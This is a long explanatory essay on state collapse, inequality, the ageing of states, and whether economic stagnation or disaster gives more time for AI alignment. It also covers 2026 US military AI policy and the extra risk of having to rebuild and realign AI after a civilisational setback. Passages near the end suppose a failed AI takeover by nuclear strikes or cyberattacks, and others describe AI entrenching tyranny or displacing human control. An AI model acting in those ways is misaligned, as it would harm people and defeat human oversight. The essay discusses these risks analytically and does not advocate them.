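According to Wismayer in *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp thinks every state grew out of at least one of three conditions. The first is lootable resources, which rulers can easily see, seize and store. Grain is the classic case, because it ripens at a known time and keeps for years, so a tax collector can count it and carry it off. The second is monopolisable weapons. Almost anyone could make a flint spear, but bronze needed scarce metals and skilled smiths, so whoever controlled the supply could arm only their own men. The third is "caged land", which people cannot easily leave. Egyptian farmers, for example, could not easily move away when taxes rose, because there was desert on both sides of their land.

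Kemp finds all three conditions in the modern world. Data and fossil fuels are lootable, nuclear weapons and autonomous drones are monopolisable, and borders and mass surveillance make it hard to escape. In the book, Kemp says companies gather data from across the internet and use it "to automate cognition" (quoted in Kilian, 2025, *The Cost of Greatness*).

Data is unusual loot because the owner still has it after someone copies it. In an economy run on AI, data centres would be more like grain, since a government can find, tax or seize them. They are large and expensive, and they need a great deal of electricity. A thief can copy a model, but the copy is of little use without the chips to run it.

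Drones are cheap enough for rebels to buy, so a government would find it hard to monopolise individual drones. It would have a more lasting advantage if only its own data centres could run the AI that directs thousands of them at once. AI could also weaken people's threat to leave, even with open borders, because rulers would lose little from emigration if machines did most of the work.

### How inequality could bring down a state

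One of Kemp's main examples is Çatalhöyük, a town founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For roughly a thousand years, its houses were similar in size, men and women ate the same food, and there were no fortifications. Then some houses grew larger than others. Economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries after that the town was empty.

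Kemp sees the same sequence in many later societies, including Cahokia in North America and Tiwanaku in the Andes. Before these societies declined, some houses became much bigger, elite graves became richer, and rulers built more monuments. He thinks the rich used their wealth to gain political power, used that power to take more, and competed with one another for status, much as in Turchin's account of elite overproduction. Rulers preoccupied with keeping power then handled droughts and invasions badly.

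These cases show that inequality often rose before a decline, but not how often it rose without one. Large houses and monuments are also signs of a successful state, and many states lasted for centuries after building them. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare equal and unequal societies that faced similar shocks.

*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show how an apparently strong state could fall suddenly. In the model, factions within a state choose between accepting their position and rebelling, which carries a penalty. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data, so they checked the model by varying its assumptions. Their result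 makes Kemp's mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common it was.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

The statistical evidence comes from *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which Kemp built with a research assistant. It gives start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021. Kemp left out city-states and 30 cases, such as the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, where the dates or the existence of a state were too uncertain.

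Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used the data to test whether states become more likely to end as they get older. Kemp, one of the researchers, later wrote about the work in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), where he gives the sample as 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800. The team also analysed 291 cases from Seshat, a larger historical databank.

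Their method, survival analysis, is common in medicine. For each age, it estimates the risk of ending among the states that had lasted that long. If age made no difference, the share of states surviving for t years would be

e^(−λt),

where λ is a constant yearly risk. Instead, both datasets showed the risk rising for about two centuries and then staying high. The pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in quarrels over the succession. An earlier study of only 42 empires had found no effect of age.

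A state's risk of collapse stops rising at 200 years. The average lifespan of states in Kemp's book is 326 years, but only 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres. Kemp takes the shorter lifespan of large empires as evidence that the largest states are the most fragile.

Many of these endings were not collapses. The dataset also counts coups, changes of dynasty, and reorganisations such as Rome's change from republic to empire. CSER warns that the current version does not separate these from cases where a society lost much of its population and wealth. The study is therefore better evidence about how long regimes last than about collapse as defined here.

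The rise in risk may also come partly from gaps in the historical record. A state that lasted ten years is less likely to leave ruins or appear in chronicles than one that lasted three hundred. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, gives the example of England's eleven-year Commonwealth, which historians might class as a revolutionary period rather than a state. Wand assumes that the yearly risk never changes, but that a state lasting t years has only a

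1 − e^(−pt)

chance of entering the data, where p measures how quickly a state leaves enough traces. The table shows what researchers would see if the true risk were 0.5 per cent a year and p were 0.01.

| Age in years | Chance that a state ending at this age is in the data | True yearly risk | Apparent yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
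| 100 | 63% | 0.5% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48% |

In this example, states do not age, but in the data their risk appears to climb for two centuries and then level off. The average recorded lifespan is 267 years, although the true average is 200. When Wand fitted this kind of model to historical data, it did about as well as the ageing model on Kemp's dataset and slightly worse on the Seshat data. Wand presents this as a warning about historical data rather than a refutation.

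The same bias could explain part of the difference between large and small states. An empire of a million square kilometres appears in the historical record even if it lasted only twenty years, while an equally short-lived small kingdom may have left no record. Small states as a group would then look more durable than they were.

Archaeological evidence avoids some of this problem. The populations of Europe's first farmers and of the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks in the period before a collapse. That suggests a real loss of resilience, but the evidence covers only these two groups of societies.

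Even if states age, the study doesn't show that inequality is the reason. Scheffer and colleagues list it as one potential cause, along with environmental damage, institutions that extract wealth, and growing complexity, which is Tainter's explanation. They didn't test these causes against one another. The levelling off at 200 years fits Kemp's view only if inequality also stops rising or stops doing further harm. Inequality has a limit, because rulers have to leave people enough to live on. By one estimate in the BBC article, the late Western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to that limit.

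### Why the next collapse could be worse

Kemp thinks ordinary people often did better after a collapse, because they no longer had to pay taxes or do forced labour. He cites skeletal evidence that by the end of the Western Roman Empire, people in its territory were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and that Mediterranean populations grew taller again only after Rome declined. He also cites Somalia, where he says maternal mortality fell by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991.

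These averages can hide heavy losses. Adult skeletons come only from people who survived childhood, and survivors of a disaster may eat better partly because fewer people share the land. In Somalia, the same decade began with a famine that killed more than 200,000 people.

A modern collapse would differ from earlier ones. A Roman farmer could keep growing food after the empire collapsed, but most people today depend on distant farms, power stations and factories. Some states also have nuclear weapons, which desperate leaders could use during a breakdown. Earlier collapses were regional, whereas Kemp describes today's world as a single "Global Goliath" whose parts could fail together. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes Kemp and his colleagues suggesting that instability in a superpower such as the United States could set off a domino effect in other countries.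 Kemp compares humanity's position to a ladder without rungs, because the higher people have climbed, the further they would fall.

Kemp still sees some hope in a deep collapse, which he says in the book could discredit old institutions and equalise wealth, leaving "fertile soil for democracy". That would require the survivors to avoid nuclear war and feed themselves, and his own account of modern dependence makes both doubtful.

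### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in the United States is a small test of how easily faults spread. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office software, Microsoft 365, failed for almost 24 hours. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every flight in the country. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) traces the grounding to an FAA site in Arkansas, where work to replace copper wires with fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) puts that day's cancellations at 12,462.

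More failures followed. On the 16th, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several other large banks. The next day, an internal update disrupted Apple's services, and routine maintenance slowed a classified network at the National Security Agency.

Officials said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that cyberattacks had caused them, which counts against the idea that one failure was causing the next across the economy. But the FAA and Chase failures show how far a single fault can spread within one industry. Engineers fixed these problems in about a day or less, while electricity, telephones and most other services still worked. Repairs would be much harder if several of those services failed together.

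AI may still have contributed indirectly. McMillan (2026) reports in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that AI tools are finding so many flaws in critical software that companies are installing patches quickly and messily. Separate outages could then become more common at the same time, even if none causes another.

### Domination without collapse

AI could instead help a tyranny last indefinitely. Some writers on existential risk call this outcome a "world in chains". If it were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, even though the state never collapsed. Kemp warns of a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom.

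AI could replace soldiers who might mutiny, and it could also help rulers discover a plot before the plotters found many allies. In Lawson and Oak's model, inequality brings down a state because some faction eventually expects to gain more than it would lose by rebelling. If AI made every rebellion hopeless, inequality could keep rising without bringing down the state.

A regime would need to be far more stable than past states to last indefinitely. With a constant yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, as in the table, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent. Suppressing revolts would help, but rival states could still attack, and the regime's leaders could still fight over control of the machines. An automated army would also create a new weakness, because anyone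 who gained control of its software could take it over. A faulty update might also disable it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, government and other institutions through the same incentives that lead companies and governments to adopt AI today. This wouldn't require a dictator, a single breakthrough or an openly hostile AI. Even the people at the top could eventually lose control of the institutions they nominally ran. Kemp's remedy of spreading power among citizens would then have to include ensuring that humans still make the important decisions.

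*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is doubtful if Kemp is right that inequality makes societies fragile. A war or revolt could cut off the supply of chips and electricity before machines replaced the people whose cooperation a regime needed.

### Citizen juries

Kemp's main remedy is wider democracy. He wants juries of randomly chosen citizens, briefed by independent experts, to help decide whether dangerous technologies should go ahead. He thinks a jury of 100 Americans would almost certainly have rejected the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, when Germany had already surrendered and some physicists had raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In a talk reported in Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, he suggested that such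 juries should also have a say on AI. He would also make companies and states pay for the damage they cause, and limit personal wealth to $10 million.

His guess about the atomic bomb is hard to test. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities, though a jury that had heard about the risks beforehand might have thought differently. There is better evidence from Ireland that ordinary people can handle difficult questions. A citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected members recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But the Irish government wanted the assembly's advice, whereas companies and armies that expected to gain from AI might resist a jury's decision.

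The ageing study gives Kemp's remedy little support. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival. Kemp could reply that hardly any state before 1800 was democratic in the modern sense, so the data cannot show how well democracy works. Scheffer also thinks modern technology and international economic cooperation may make states more stable than they used to be.

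Reviewers have doubted both Kemp's history and his proposals. In the excerpts on Book Marks' page for *Goliath's Curse*, one reviewer calls his prescriptions "too general to be comforting". Another notes that he admits to much educated guesswork about early societies, and thinks his thesis later begins to "fray badly".

Kemp argues that Goliaths spread because an aggressive state frightens its neighbours into arming themselves and accepting strong rulers. A country whose citizens voted to slow down AI could face the same pressure from a rival that did not slow down. Juries could help citizens restrain their own government, but safely restraining an arms race would first require treaties and ways to check that other countries were keeping them.

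## Whether stagnation or disaster gives more time to make AI safe

If citizens voted to slow AI down, alignment researchers would have more time. A stagnant economy or a disaster might also give them more time, and in the 2010s a few writers on AI argued about whether either would make the world safer.

Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, reported often hearing from academics, philanthropists and engineers that further progress should be very valuable because past progress brought large gains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, agreed that growth is generally good but suspected an exception for a world on its way to superintelligence. FAI stands for "friendly AI", his term for an aligned superintelligence.

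### Work that more people can't speed up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, thought alignment needed a deep mathematical theory of how to give a system the right goals and how it could rewrite itself many times without changing them. Such work is largely serial, because each insight depends on the one before. Unaligned AI looked easier to assemble from many pieces, which different teams could build in parallel, and raw computing power could make up for poor understanding. Faster economic growth pays for more people and computers in both fields, but it helps the parallel work on unaligned AI more.

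Suppose that solving alignment takes 18 years of serial work and 2 years of work that can be split among people, while building advanced AI takes 2 years of serial work and 22 years of work that can be split. With today's resources, alignment takes 20 years and AI takes 24, so the builders learn how to make AI safe before they finish it. Doubling the resources halves only the work that can be split, so alignment would take 19 years and AI would take 13.

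| | Years to solve alignment | Years to build AI | Alignment's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's resources | 20 | 24 | 4 years |
| Twice the people and computers | 19 | 13 | −6 years |
| Half the people and computers | 22 | 46 | 24 years |
| Same people, each working twice as fast | 10 | 12 | 2 years |

Yudkowsky wished that AI were due in 2055 rather than 2035. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up the economy. He wasn't proposing to slow it on purpose, which he considered risky and unlikely to have much effect.

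Wei Dai, who commented on the post, reached a similar conclusion without relying on serial work. Suppose unaligned AI takes 1,000 units of work and aligned AI takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Unaligned AI arrives in 100 years if the economy stagnates, and in about 36 if both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year. In both cases, alignment researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units when it arrives. Stagnation helps only by allowing more years for something to raise the ratio of alignment work to work on unaligned AI. Yudkowsky hoped that the movement most likely to support safety work would raise it, since the movement was growing faster than the economy. But another commenter, owencb, thought the movement's growth probably depended partly on the economy's. Owencb also expected richer societies to put a larger share of their money into work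 with no quick return, such as alignment research.

Katja Grace, who also studies the future of AI, replied that growth should make research less parallel. If income per person rises and the population stays the same, there is no obvious reason for the number of researchers to change. Each researcher gets more done, so one person can do in sequence what several people used to do side by side. The last row of the table shows this case, in which alignment still comes first.

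The answer depends on what the extra money buys. Better tools free a mathematician from chores but may not help much with the hardest thinking, and AI companies have spent much of their money on more staff and far more chips. Both points support Yudkowsky's view. But AI that could do the hardest thinking itself would bring the world closer to the one Grace describes.

### Growth and war

In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik passes on two more replies, both from the researcher Carl Shulman. The first is that prosperity and rising incomes tend to go with liberal values, stable democracy and peace. The second is that AI progress may be only weakly related to general growth. If slow growth caused wars, and the wars set off a race to build AI, slow growth would bring AI sooner.

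Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, was not sure that the first reply settled the matter. A richer world is probably wiser, but AI might arrive when the world reaches a certain level of wealth, however long that takes. The question is then whether people would be wiser at that level if they had reached it slowly. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they came close to building AI. Their institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have lacked the centuries of experience that people have gained since then. On the other hand, he notes that conditions today are fairly good, and a long wait gives them time to get worse.

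In the longest exchange in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, listed five claims that Yudkowsky's argument needed, including that AI would come quite soon and that a theory of stable goals would decide whether it went well. He gave each claim at most a 50 per cent chance, and all five together less than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. His own probabilities for the steps he considered relevant multiply to between a half and two-thirds.

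Part of this gap came from an older disagreement. Yudkowsky expected a single project's AI to improve itself so fast that little else would matter, and Christiano thought this was unlikely.

Christiano's better argument was that growth speeds up whatever people are trying to do, but speeds up wars and accidents less, and natural disasters not at all. A world that reaches advanced AI sooner should therefore go through fewer wars on the way. If a major war has a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one before AI arrives is 18 per cent if AI takes 20 years and 33 per cent if it takes 40. Christiano expected AI to be less safe if the people running it were trying to win a war.

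Yudkowsky doubted that moderately slower growth leads to world wars. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on this, since it assumes only that the rate of wars is largely independent of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model favours faster progress for much the same reason. But Yudkowsky can use this reasoning too. If alignment depends on slow chains of insight that growth doesn't speed up, faster growth means fewer of them will be finished when AI arrives. The disagreement is then about whether avoiding wars before AI arrives matters more than losing those insights.

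The commenter Kawoomba thought growth might be the wrong thing to look at, because research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything else can affect it more than growth does. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but greatly speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research is small enough for this to happen. Luke_A_Somers, another commenter, preferred high growth with total peace to the reverse, because companies seemed more likely than a nation at war to be satisfied with AI that is only a tool. That reasoning now looks wrong, since companies in peacetime have built AI agents to meet customer demand.

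### From disaster to a reckless race

Tomasik also wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that links disasters, including financial collapse, to war. Governments at war, or afraid of it, would race to build AI, and each would use whatever worked first. The winner would have little reason to consider the values of other groups, which a slower and more cooperative project could make room for. Tomasik guessed that a race could make the future 10 to 1,000 per cent worse.

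His nuclear precedents support the claim that war leads to racing. Besides the American and Pakistani programmes, he lists Germany's in the Second World War, the Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes of the Cold War, India's after its conflict with China, and Israel's, which came out of conflicts with its neighbours. But all these countries tried to build a bomb, so we can't tell from them how many wars led to no such programme.

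There is less evidence that disaster leads to war. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, which contributed to the Second World War, but the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead to war between great powers. Economic trouble can even make a government less warlike. In his other paper, Tomasik cites the arms control specialist Steven Pifer, who suggested that a worsening economy might push Russia towards disarmament agreements because the country would struggle to pay for its weapons. Tomasik adds that a government short of money might instead spend less on studying the risks of new technology.

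Some invented figures show how much the effect shrinks at each step from disaster to AI catastrophe. Suppose a disaster raises the chance of a major war from 10 to 20 per cent, and a war raises the chance of a reckless AI race from 40 to 80 per cent. The disaster then raises the chance of a race only from 44 to 48 per cent. If AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe after a race and a 15 per cent chance otherwise, the total risk rises by 0.6 percentage points. A year's delay could offset that if a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one point, as in the earlier delay calculation. But if the disaster is itself a major war, the chance of a race rises to 80 per cent and the total risk by 5.4 points, which would take more than five years' delay to offset.

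Tomasik allows that a severe disaster might help by reducing output and slowing technology, which would give people more time to reflect on technology's risks. But he thinks prosperity also helps, because a prosperous society has more people with time to think about such questions and less hostility between groups.

A disaster could also give rivals a shared enemy. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, researchers set two groups of boys at a summer camp against each other, then reconciled them by giving them problems they could solve only together. Cooperation on climate change might similarly prepare governments for the harder task of cooperating on AI. The United Nations is a partial precedent, since its founders wanted to prevent another world war. Tomasik calls this idea extremely speculative and thinks wars more often lead to further wars, as the First World War led to the Second.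 Rival governments also have no equivalent of the adults who chose the boys' problems and stopped their fights.

Rob Bensinger, who commented on Yudkowsky's post, also expected most disasters to make things worse. He thought AI research after one might be more military, more centralised and more short-sighted, and could even go faster. But he offered two reasons a disaster might help. Survivors might take existential risks more seriously, especially if AI had caused the disaster. And if power fell to a few dictators, it would be easier to explain the dangers of AI to them than to millions of voters. The second argument holds only if the dictators would act on the explanation, and fear of their rivals could easily stop them.

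### A view centred on suffering

Tomasik asks what someone should think about disasters if their main aim is to reduce suffering. The strictest version of this ethics, pure negative utilitarianism, gives no weight to happiness. Under this view, a future in which people or AI systems spread through space could be terrible even if most of its inhabitants were content, because the unhappy minority might be enormous. Tomasik worries in particular about computer programs that can suffer and that nobody has a reason to protect.

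Someone with this view might not mind human extinction, since it could prevent all that suffering. But Tomasik thought in 2013 that they might still have reason to oppose disasters, because most would leave survivors who could still colonise space but might build their AI in a harsher and less cooperative world. This argument didn't extend to shelters or other recovery plans, because those help people survive without preventing the disorder.

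In July 2015 he added a note saying he had become less hopeful about this conclusion. Some dangers, such as engineered pathogens, seemed to have a significant chance of killing everyone compared with their chance of merely causing disorder. He therefore no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI. He made an exception for AI because a system that wiped out humanity would probably still colonise space. The essay also says nobody should support disasters, partly because so many people care about preventing them.

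In the note, Tomasik revises how bad he thinks a disaster would be, but not his account of how war affects AI. Readers who think extinction is among the worst possible outcomes can accept that account and draw the opposite conclusion from the note. If engineered pathogens are more likely to kill everyone than he first thought, these readers have more reason to prevent such pathogens.

### Alignment research is less serial now

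In 2013 only a few people worked on alignment, and much of their work was mathematics and philosophy. Much of the research now consists of experiments on large models. Researchers train a model to misbehave and test ways of catching it, or trace the internal steps that lead to its answers. Different teams can run these experiments at the same time, and many of them need a lot of computing power. The experiments also require a capable model, so slowing AI would delay some safety work too.

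This weakens Yudkowsky's argument without refuting it. In the earlier example, suppose alignment still takes 20 years but only 8 of them are serial. Doubling the resources then shortens alignment to 14 years and AI to 13, so AI comes first by one year rather than six. Some of the remaining work may be as slow as he expected, such as finding out whether methods that work on today's models would also work on a superintelligence.

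A slump also looks more dangerous if alignment needs money, because companies short of cash might cut safety research before the work that brings in customers. Suppose they halve the resources for building AI, which then takes 46 years, but cut those for alignment to a quarter. Alignment as Yudkowsky described it would take 26 years and be ready in time. If only 8 years of the alignment work were serial, it would take 56 years and finish ten years after the AI.

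### Rivalry and military AI in 2026

Recent American policy gives some evidence of how rivalry affects caution. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, issued three memos on AI and innovation. They set an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) starts from President Trump's policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI.

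Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo in which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, writes that military AI will be a race, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" could by itself refer to agreement between government offices rather than the behaviour of AI systems, but Hegseth's attitude to testing is clear from his remarks in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that block progress, and said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach measures success by how fast the military adopts a technology, not by how reliable it is.

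This fits Tomasik's view that conflict makes governments more willing to take risks. He expected racing governments to cut corners on safety, and Hegseth has told officials to accept more risk to move faster. The memo came out several weeks before the American and Israeli war on Iran began, which suggests that rivalry can make governments take more risks even without a war.

The evidence is weaker on whether conflict speeds up AI itself. The memo, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, attributes the race to accelerating innovation in private companies. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified military networks. The department is hurrying to use models that companies developed mainly for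 other customers. A war might lead it to pay for faster development too. But the memos show only what officials intended, and nobody can observe how quickly they would have moved without a rival.

### Which shocks would give more time

Yudkowsky's argument applies to a long, peaceful stagnation like Japan's since the early 1990s, but it mattered more when AI seemed far away. He compared growth of 4 per cent a year with growth of 1 per cent. If AI were to arrive in 2035, slower growth from 2013 onwards would leave the economy 47 per cent smaller by then than faster growth would. If AI is three years away, the difference is only 8 per cent. General stagnation would now give researchers little extra time, unless forecasts of AI's arrival are wrong by decades.

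A financial crash would take effect faster than stagnation. It would help alignment if it cut spending on AI, left safety teams in place and didn't turn countries against one another, but the cut in spending might not last. A crash would be more dangerous if governments took over failing AI companies for military use, because the work could then continue with fewer outside checks.

Pandemics and climate disasters are harder to classify because they give countries a common problem but also things to fight over. In 2020 scientists around the world shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus within weeks of the first reported cases, while governments competed for masks and later for vaccines.

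Tomasik's argument applies best to a war between great powers, because governments might spend any extra years on secret military projects rather than on alignment. The most useful shock for safety would be a serious AI accident that killed few people and could not be blamed on a foreign enemy. It would draw attention to the dangers of AI, whereas a recession reduces funding for everyone, including people working on alignment.

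## What happens if AI has to be built again after a collapse

Disaster could also strike after researchers had made AI safe. The philosopher William MacAskill considers this case in "Rerunning the Time of Perils", a draft he posted on an online forum for comment. The "time of perils" is the period when people can destroy civilisation but can't yet reliably protect it. Many writers expect humanity to go through it only once, and either fail or emerge safely with the help of aligned superintelligence. MacAskill points out that a pandemic or war could still cause a catastrophic setback, a return to the technology of at least a century earlier. The survivors' descendants would then have to build advanced AI and solve the alignment problem again. He calls the extra existential risk from such setbacks Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to roll the same boulder uphill forever.

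### How much risk a second run adds

Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first run, which lasts from now until people have solved alignment for superintelligence. Let q be the chance that a society which survives the first run later suffers a catastrophic setback. Assume for now that the second run is as dangerous as the first. Humanity then fails in the first run with probability p. To fail in the second, it has to survive the first (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and then fail (p). The total is

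p + (1 − p) × q × p.

MacAskill sets p at about 17 per cent, from Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 total existential risk this century, and supposes that q is 10 per cent. The second run then adds 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, for a total of 18.4 per cent.

The second run could also end in a setback, and so could the third. Let E be the chance of an existential catastrophe over all the runs together. Each setback returns humanity to the start, where its chance of eventual catastrophe is E again, so

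E = p + (1 − p) × q × E,

which gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p) × q).

With the same figures, E is 18.5 per cent. The later runs add only a tenth of a percentage point because two setbacks in a row are unlikely. If q were 50 per cent, E would be 29 per cent.

Counting setbacks raises the estimated risk from some dangers more than from others. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear war sets society back after superintelligence has been built, and building AI again carries a 10 per cent existential risk, the indirect risk is 0.5 per cent, five times the direct one.

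It is still usually better to reduce p than q, because p applies to every run. A small cut in p lowers E in proportion to 1 − q, while an equal cut in q lowers it in proportion to p × (1 − p). The two cuts have the same effect when q equals 1 − p × (1 − p), which is 86 per cent if p is 17 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, cutting p by one point lowers E as much as cutting q by about six, so work on setbacks is the better investment only if a point off q costs less than about a sixth as much as a point off p. A commenter suggested comparing proportional cuts instead, but these favour p even more. Halving q would lower E by 0.8 points, and halving p would lower it by 9.2.

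Building AI a second time may also be more dangerous than the first. MacAskill suspects that today's society is handling AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar. If the risk were 5 per cent the first time and 20 per cent the second, a 10 per cent chance of a setback would add 1.9 percentage points to the total risk, more than a third of the original 5 per cent.

### How a society with superintelligence could fall

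An engineered pandemic is one of the more likely causes of a setback. AI could make it easy to design pathogens long before countries had built defences against them. But even the worst pathogen would have trouble reaching remote islanders, submarine crews and researchers in Antarctica, so a collapse is more likely than extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, especially in New Zealand and parts of South America, though an arms race over AI might enlarge nuclear arsenals first.

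A failed AI takeover could do similar damage. A group of AI systems might try to seize power and lose to humans and aligned AI, but only after nuclear strikes or cyberattacks had destroyed most of the electricity grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes such a disaster from an existential catastrophe by whether humanity can recover, which requires that the survivors keep or can restore enough capacity for a viable civilisation and a real say in its direction. They don't have to rebuild today's institutions or technologies.

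MacAskill's slowest route combines a ban on AI with falling fertility. After some frightening accidents, a religious or political movement might persuade every country to ban advanced AI. The population would keep shrinking, as in Hanson's innovation pause, until only a few hundred million people were left, too few to make advanced chips. This decline would be too slow to count as a collapse, but people would face the alignment problem again once the population recovered.

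### Would superintelligence prevent the next disaster?

If aligned superintelligence prevented pandemics and wars as well as its advocates hope, q would be close to zero and Sisyphus risk would hardly matter. MacAskill replies that rivalry between powers could continue after superintelligence arrives, and that defences take time to build even with excellent advice. A commenter who agreed with him noted that he gives little argument for this view.

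Another commenter saw a problem with the draft's definition of the first run, which originally ended only when the world had both aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. A society that secure would have little to fear from later disasters. MacAskill agreed that the run should end when people have solved alignment, which could be well before they have good governance. q then depends largely on the time between the two. If the chance of a setback is 1 per cent a year, q is about 10 per cent over ten years and 40 per cent over fifty.

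One reader thought 10 per cent was too high. Robots don't catch diseases or need farms, and a few AI systems could hold expert knowledge in nearly every field. Once robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories, even a pandemic that killed almost everyone might not destroy the technology. This argument is weaker for nuclear war, which would destroy machines as well as people. Even so, survivors would try hard to keep a superintelligence running on whatever hardware was left, and it could tell them how to make more.

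MacAskill also thinks q would be lower if one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI, because fewer governments could then start a global war. He accepts that a malevolent or incompetent coalition would be terrifying. A commenter added that trying to put one coalition in control could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

### Would knowledge of alignment survive?

Rebuilding AI would be safer if people still knew how to align it. MacAskill expects them to lose almost all of this knowledge unless someone makes a special effort to save it. Most alignment research exists only as digital files. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away without power, and consumer models may start losing data within a few years. Hard drives last longer, but after decades of disuse their moving parts often need expert repair.

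More durable storage exists. The software company GitHub has stored copies of its users' code in an Arctic vault, on film that should last 500 to 1,000 years. Microsoft researchers use a laser to write data into glass, which could preserve it for more than 10,000 years (Nature Asia, *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage*, 2026). A piece the size of a drinks coaster holds nearly 5 terabytes, or about two million books (Abdullahi, *Microsoft Unveils Glass Storage That Could Preserve Data for 10,000 Years*, 2026). An AI model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, so it would easily fit. But survivors would need a special microscope and decoding software to read the glass.

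Survivors would also need working computers to run a saved model. Capacitors dry out and solder joints crack over decades, and some systems won't start without contacting the manufacturer's servers. By the time survivors could power a data centre again, most of its machines would no longer work, so they would have to recreate much of the chip industry first.

Paper and microfilm are much easier to read and can last for centuries. MacAskill suggests using them to store the main findings of alignment research in several places. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from collapse, recounts that Harvard University considered a similar but larger project after the Second World War. Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the chief librarian about microfilming the books that a later civilisation would need. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it because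 they feared causing a panic and thought that libraries in university towns would probably survive.

Survivors might not understand the stored knowledge they found. *Irrecoverable collapse* reports very little research on how to make such knowledge understandable to a low-tech society whose language and culture have changed. Even a clear textbook would leave out skills that researchers learn by practice, such as how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) compares this to the difference between knowing what a bicycle is and knowing how to ride one. If 2,000 people had the skills and a disaster killed 99 per cent of humanity at random, about 20 of them would be left, scattered and busy finding food. Farming skills would survive much better because many millions of people have them.

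Some commenters were more hopeful. One thought the most important ideas in AI would fit into a small book. Another expected a huge effort to recover the old civilisation's knowledge, because investors and scientists could profit from knowing which technologies had worked. Survivors might also rediscover alignment methods as they rebuilt AI, since some, such as training by reward, are used both to build AI and to align it.

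One commenter suggested that the worst combination might be to remember how to build powerful AI but forget how to align it. The commenter then wondered whether the opposite was true, because knowing how to build capable models would let researchers start experimenting on them earlier.

### Bad luck or a hard problem

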